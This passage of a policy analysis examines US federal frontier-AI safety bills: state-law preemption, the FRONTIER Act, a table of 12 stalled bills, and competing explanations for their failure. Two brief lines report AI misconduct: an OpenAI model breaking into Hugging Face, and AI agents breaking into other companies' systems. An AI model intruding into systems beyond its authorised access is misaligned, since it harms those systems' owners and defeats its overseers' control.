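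A better argument is that states can't regulate well. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for audits. Auditors will be tempted to compete by being easy to please. Bullock complains that xAI satisfies California's law with a bare-bones framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. A federal agency could set minimum standards, and license auditors and revoke their licenses. It could also hire more experts than a state could, and would be more useful in a later emergency if it started learning now.

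The FRONTIER Act would only partly solve the auditor problem. Developers would still choose their verifiers, but only from a licensed list and under conflict-of-interest rules. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A verifier that carelessly approved a dangerous model could lose its license but would not have to compensate the victims.

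### The case for keeping state laws

States have passed frontier safety laws, but Congress has not. ARI's Brad Carson told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one and called preemption a "generational mistake".

The most important laws lost to preemption may be ones that states haven't passed yet. The three existing state laws are modest, and their supporters meant them as a first step. If models become more dangerous, states may pass rules in 2028 that they would have rejected in 2026. A permanent federal ceiling would block those rules in the areas where the federal standard is most likely to need improvement.

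Federal rules also depend on the administration that enforces them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, and if his department wrote vague standards, the country could end up with less protection than California has now. H.R. 9925 reduces this danger by letting state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue developers, though they could enforce only the standards Commerce had written.

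The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Bullock calls the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because of its broad preemption. Bullock says it would be "a very reasonable compromise" for Congress to displace state rules only where it creates robust federal versions. Americans for Responsible Innovation also accepts narrow preemption, with conditions, in its framework for federal legislation. H.R. 9925 comes fairly close to Bullock's compromise, apart from its timing, its loose wording on incidents and its lack of an end date.

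### Supporters and opponents

Safety groups objected to the June draft mainly because of preemption. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that it did not justify overriding the states.

The FRONTIER Act got a warmer reception. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on a forum popular with safety researchers, welcomed how quickly the bill was introduced and had already called the June draft "the best AI bill that Congress hasn't introduced yet". Americans for Responsible Innovation credited the sponsors with fixing some problems and liked the power to halt a model. But it criticized the bill's permanent and immediate preemption, and said Congress should seriously debate whether developers should be the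 ones to decide if a risky model's benefits justify its release.

ARI also said the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. That is a little unfair, since any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But the bill doesn't bar companies from firing employees who do, and it omits even the weak protections in the June draft.

Groups with other priorities were divided too. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, endorsed the FRONTIER Act. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, had strongly opposed the June draft. TechNet, which represents technology executives, called that draft "a constructive starting point".

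### Revisions before the next Congress

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, pushed for a markup in September 2026. After the OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). On September 16, Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The next month, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

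In November, Trahan proposed revisions that would let states keep stronger laws. An outline for a SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would do the same. Both proposals would make the federal standard a minimum instead of a maximum, so a state could require incident reports within 24 hours even if Congress allowed 72.

A national minimum that lets states set stricter rules answers the safety groups' main objection, but it removes most of what preemption's supporters wanted. A developer that must still follow the strictest state's rules gains little from it, and Republicans who joined the negotiations to limit state regulation have less reason to stay.

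Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should make a floor easier to pass. But the sponsors of H.R. 9925 will have to reintroduce it, and they will still need the signature of Trump, who has been asking Congress since 2025 to override state AI laws.

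## Why none of the bills became law: the explanations compared

Members of Congress introduced the 12 bills below between 2023 and 2025. Safety groups backed some much more strongly than others. The bills went to different committees and stalled at different stages, so comparing them provides a rough test of the usual explanations for failure.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Committee | Furthest stage | Status on December 6, 2026 |
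|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act (2023) | Markey; Lieu, Beyer, Buck | Armed Services, both chambers | Weaker provision in the fiscal 2025 NDAA | Expired |
| Section 230 bill, S. 1993 (2023) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Senate Commerce | Request for unanimous consent; Cruz objected | Expired |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (2023) | Thune, Klobuchar | Senate Commerce | Committee approval | Expired |
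| Future of AI Innovation Act (2024) | Cantwell, Young | Senate Commerce | Senate calendar | Expired; 2026 version in committee |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (2024) | Obernolte, Lieu | House Science | Committee approval | Expired; similar 2026 bill has committee approval |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | Senate Commerce | Referral | Expired |
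| Chip Security Act (2025) | Cotton; Huizenga, Foster | Senate Banking; House Foreign Affairs | House committee approval, 42 to 0 | Pending; reportedly in the NDAA deal |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (2025) | Grassley, Coons; Obernolte, Lieu | Senate HELP; House Education and Workforce | Referral | Pending |
| RISE Act (2025) | Lummis | Senate Commerce | Referral | Pending |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Durbin, Hawley | Senate Judiciary | Referral | Pending |
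| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Senate Commerce | Referral | Pending |
| GAIN AI Act (2025) | Banks; Moolenaar | Senate Banking; House Foreign Affairs | Senate passage inside the fiscal 2026 NDAA | Pending; negotiators dropped it from that NDAA |

### Most bills fail

Members of the 118th Congress introduced more than 10,500 House bills and 5,600 Senate bills, and 274 became law, or about 1.7%. This figure somewhat understates sponsors' success, because Congress also folds the text of some bills into larger ones. But dozens of the 274 laws only named post offices and veterans' clinics.

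If each of the 12 bills had a 1.7% chance, and their fates were independent, the probability of all of them failing would be

0.983^12 ≈ 0.81.

If sponsors from both parties and organized support had raised each bill's chance of becoming law to 10%, there would still have been a 28% chance that all 12 failed, assuming their fates were independent. The real figure is probably higher, because half of the bills went to the same committee, Senate Commerce, so their fates were linked.

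Few other AI bills have become law either. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the reporting arm of a government watchdog, cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. In August, Steptoe's tracker listed only one AI bill as enacted, though the tracker doesn't cover every bill.

Few bills become law, so the failure of these bills needs little explanation. But that doesn't explain why some bills got much further than others. According to Steptoe, the House passed two bills on January 20, 2026 to help small businesses learn about AI, and in June it passed a children's online safety package that covers chatbots. No bill in the table passed either chamber on its own.

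### Committee chairs

A chair can stop a bill by ignoring it. If that were the main obstacle, bills with friendly chairs should have done much better.

Bills backed by committee chairs did somewhat better. Maria Cantwell chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 and got her own bill through it. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, championed the Chip Security Act. But Cantwell's bill then expired on the Senate calendar without passing, so a chair's support isn't enough to make a bill law.

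Five bills never got past referral. The Romney bill failed because its sponsors introduced it only 15 days before the Congress ended. The AI Risk Evaluation Act best fits the explanation that hostile committee chairs stopped the bills, since Ted Cruz chairs the committee that has it and has fought federal AI oversight for years. But his committee also took no action on the RISE Act, which would shield developers from lawsuits, so his dislike of regulation can't be the only reason bills stall there. The AI LEAD Act went to the Judiciary Committee, whose chairman, Chuck Grassley, didn't schedule a markup for it either, even though he cared enough about AI to have written the whistleblower bill.

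Committee chairs have limited time, and most spend it on their own priorities. That seems to explain most of these cases better than hostility does.

### The White House

Trump's opposition can't explain why the bills to make the AI Safety Institute permanent failed, because they failed while President Biden, whose administration created the institute, was in office. It also can't explain the end of the Romney bill, or why Congress still hasn't passed a statute for the institute, which Trump's own Commerce Secretary kept and renamed CAISI.

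White House opposition mattered for the GAIN AI Act, which negotiators dropped after the administration and Nvidia lobbied against it. It probably also discouraged work on the AI Risk Evaluation Act, since few committee leaders want to spend weeks on a bill the president is likely to veto.

Passing a bill is harder than blocking one for any group, including the White House. The administration has been much better at stopping AI bills than at passing them. Trump wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but Congress left the override out of both the 2025 budget law and that year's NDAA.

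### Lobbying and campaign money

The usual explanation involving money is that AI companies spent enough to kill the bills they disliked. If it is right, bills should have failed when companies opposed them and succeeded when companies supported them.

Technology companies have spent heavily on lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put first-quarter lobbying by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations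 at $20 million.

Safety groups spend much less on lobbying than AI companies do. ARI spent $2.81 million between April 2024 and January 2026, according to Legis1. The three AI companies spent about $18.5 million in 2024 and 2025, six to seven times as much. The overall gap is smaller because ARI is only one safety group.

These totals don't divide neatly into money for and against regulation. Anthropic supports more oversight than most of its competitors, and Meta also lobbies on matters unrelated to frontier models. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI in 2025. But it counted anyone who reported AI as an issue, which could include a hospital's lobbyist asking about diagnostic software.

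Election spending was more even. It mostly went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Its main donors are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million in 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

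Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. ARI's president, Brad Carson, leads the network's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, which had spent $18.49 million on campaigning by December 1, 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The Republican arm had spent another $7.88 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Together, that is about $26.4 million, or 71 cents for every dollar from Leading the Future. The safety side had been ahead in June, by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to figures in Fortune (2026), which cover a wider set of groups.

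All AI super PACs spent a combined $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

The safety side's super PAC network wants AI companies to be more open, but it discloses less about its own donors than the industry side does. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network, said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has disclosed giving it $20 million, but the nonprofit doesn't have to name its other backers, as Citation Needed's *Public First* notes. About three-quarters of the money that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised by the end of September came from this nonprofit. The industry side also has a nonprofit with secret donors, but Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's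 funding them* found that only Public First Action was passing money from secret donors to super PACs.

This spending can't explain the failures of 2024, because Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and Public First a few months later. Industry lobbying doesn't explain the outcomes well either. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon supported at least one of the two 2024 institute bills, but neither passed. Nvidia's trade association opposed the Chip Security Act, which became one of the most successful bills in the table. Nvidia did get its way on the GAIN AI Act, but it had the White House's support.

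It is also hard to tell how much campaign money influences legislators, because donors choose candidates who already agree with them. Public First spent nearly $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, according to Citation Needed, and she later helped draft the outline of the SAFE AI Act. The money might have influenced her, or Public First might have picked her because of views she already held.

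Win rates are no more useful. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, got a 92% success rate by giving small amounts to candidates who were going to win anyway. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's model. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that just 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

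The most expensive race shows how little an election result can prove. Public First and Leading the Future spent more than $21 million supporting and opposing, respectively, the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Industry donors may therefore have replaced one critic with another.

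The spending might still have influenced Congress through fear. A member who saw $8 million of attacks on Bores might quietly decide not to sponsor a testing bill, and no disclosure form would record that. This influence would be strongest when the super PAC never had to spend anything in the member's district. But the fear should have weakened after November. Two super PACs spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost. It was the most the industry spent on a competitive general election race.

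### Disagreement among safety groups

Safety groups asked Congress for very different things. The Center for AI Policy wanted permits, ARI organized letters supporting a voluntary institute, ControlAI wanted to ban superintelligence, and the AI Futures Project tentatively endorsed immunity for some developers.

If division among the groups was a major cause of failure, the bills that united them should have done better than the others. Several of the main groups backed the October 2024 letter supporting the institute, but Congress didn't act on it. The whistleblower bill also had broad support but never got a markup.

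The clearest case of disagreement hurting a bill's chances is the dispute over the FRONTIER Act's override of state laws, which ARI thought went too far. But most groups' complaints were about terms they hoped to change, and Republican leaders had other reasons not to hurry.

Disagreement may have done more damage by spreading a small movement's effort too thinly. The 12 bills used at least six different policy instruments and went to at least seven committees. A few lobbyists can't build relationships with the chair and members of every committee, and they also spent time defending state laws.

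### Public pressure

In a 2025 Pew survey cited by Bloomberg Government, half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about the use of AI in daily life. This kind of worry creates little pressure for a particular bill, because people who dislike AI at work may never have heard of compute thresholds.

By the 2026 election, the pressure was stronger, but much of it concerned data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers had shaped key races as Democrats won control of Congress. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Voters can oppose a data center because of its electricity use without having an opinion on who should test frontier models.

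Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to connect the two concerns with the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. It would ban new AI data centers until Congress passes a law that requires, among other things, federal approval of AI products before release. This is another licensing proposal, but tied to a far more popular cause. Steptoe still listed the bill as "Introduced" in August.

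The events of late 2026 aren't a fair test of public pressure, because Congress was in recess for much of the autumn and had only two months left after the election. The Chip Security Act is a better test. It won its unanimous committee vote in March without any comparable public campaign, so members of Congress can advance a technical bill when they care about the subject themselves.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

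The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers sexual images published without consent, shows that Congress can impose a duty on technology companies when conditions are favorable. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on May 19.

Supporters of the Take It Down Act could introduce members of Congress to victims. One was Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. The bill's lead sponsor, Ted Cruz, represented her state. Supporters of the Romney bill had to describe the victims of a hypothetical biological attack.

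The duty on companies was also narrow. Websites had to remove an image within 48 hours, but nobody had to change how they trained a model, and no official had to judge whether a model was safe. Meta and Snap supported the bill.

Melania Trump campaigned for the Take It Down Act at the Capitol, which made a veto very unlikely and gave Republicans an easy way to please the White House. Ted Cruz was about as good a sponsor as the bill could have had, since he chaired the committee that handled it in 2025.

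Civil liberties groups raised serious objections, warning that people would file false requests to get lawful speech removed and that websites would comply without checking. Those objections barely affected the vote, so a bill with enough political appeal can pass despite real doubts about its drafting.

With so many advantages at once, it is impossible to tell from this one case which mattered most. Two other bills provide a little more evidence. The DEFIANCE Act, for victims of similar images, stalled after passing the Senate, and the AI LEAD Act didn't get a markup, though its sponsors could also point to victims. Having identifiable victims therefore helps a bill but isn't enough to get it enacted. The AI LEAD Act lacked the narrow duty and White House help.

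### Chips and whistleblowers

The House versions of the Chip Security Act and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act make a closer comparison. Their sponsors introduced both on May 15, 2025. Each bill had sponsors from both parties and support from safety groups.

By December 2026, the Chip Security Act was reportedly in the final defense deal, while the whistleblower bill hadn't advanced, even though it had looked easier to pass. The whistleblower bill would cost the government little, and few organizations criticized it in public, whereas the world's most valuable chipmaker was working against the Chip Security Act.

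If industry opposition had decided the outcome, the order should have been reversed. Disagreement among safety groups doesn't explain the outcome either, because they were reasonably united on both bills.

Bill Huizenga, who led the chip bill in the House, sits on the Foreign Affairs Committee, whose chairman wanted the bill. The whistleblower bill's lead sponsors had no seat on either of its committees. The chip bill also fit naturally into the NDAA, while the whistleblower bill, an employment law for nearly every company using AI, would have been an odd addition to a defense bill.

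The subject was different too, since the chip bill is aimed at Chinese smugglers and the whistleblower bill at American employers.

The Senate passed a third bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, without objection. It protects people who report smuggling, which suggests that Congress was not opposed to protecting informants in general. The bill was much narrower than Grassley's, so the comparison is imperfect, but the three bills together indicate that the legal instrument was probably not the problem. The third bill passed the Senate because it concerned China and a committee was interested in it.

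Those two causes are hard to separate because the committees that handle China have many members who care about China. A sponsor has little control over that, but a group can choose which bills to support, and this evidence suggests it should look for one whose committee already wants to act.

The chip bill's sponsors accepted several weaker drafts in exchange for its advantages. The whistleblower bill kept its full text, partly because nobody with power over it was negotiating.

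### The case that they failed on their merits

Opponents say that many of the bills failed because they were bad, and that Congress was sensible not to regulate a technology it didn't understand. In 2023 and 2024, there was little evidence that AI could help anyone cause a catastrophe. The Romney group itself said that the models it wanted to license did not exist yet. Developers were already sharing models with a voluntary testing center, and a premature law could have locked in poor tests or a compute threshold that soon went out of date.

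This explanation deserves to be taken seriously because some of the bills were flawed. The AI Risk Evaluation Act defined loss of control far too broadly, and the Section 230 bill was far too broad in covering any "use" of generative AI.

But bad drafting looks more like a result of neglect than its cause, because committees exist partly to fix such mistakes. Most of the flaws in the AI Risk Evaluation Act would take a sentence or two to correct, and no committee has tried. The Chip Security Act had many problems in May 2025, and its drafters rewrote it several times because a committee was interested.

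Some chairs may ignore a bill because they have judged it unworthy of the committee's time, which is also a decision on the merits. This is impossible to check, because the record is the same whether a chair thinks a bill is dangerous or has never read it.

The merits argument has also weakened over time. In 2024, it was reasonable to want more evidence before licensing a model that didn't exist. That position is much harder to defend in late 2026, after AI agents have broken into other companies' systems. The argument never applied well to the whistleblower bill, because that bill was meant to produce better evidence about AI risks.

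### What later bills borrowed

Some supporters see a failed bill as a first draft, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act did become law on its second try.

The best evidence of borrowing is that the American Leadership in AI Act, Senator Blackburn's draft and Grassley's amendment to the defense bill all reuse language from earlier bills in the table.

Whether the FRONTIER Act drew on the Romney bill is less certain. The two have similar penalties and powers to stop a dangerous model, and both would put an Under Secretary of Commerce in charge. That is a lot of overlap for bills written 19 months apart by different members. Their shared 10^26 threshold is much weaker evidence, because President Biden's 2023 executive order had already used it.

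Ideas can also spread without anyone copying a bill's text. In 2026, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act that would give developers seven days to report certain incidents, according to Steptoe. Moran may have noticed that the AI Risk Evaluation Act lacked such a duty, or he may have had the same idea as the groups asking for one.

Nearly all of this borrowing has been between bills that have not passed. The exception in the table is the nuclear bill, which has a weaker counterpart in the fiscal 2025 NDAA. The chip bill could become another exception.

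Reusing a bill also requires a willing member of Congress. Romney has left the Senate, and Durbin is about to. Huizenga lost his seat in November, according to White, so if the defense deal fails, the Chip Security Act will need a new lead sponsor in the House.
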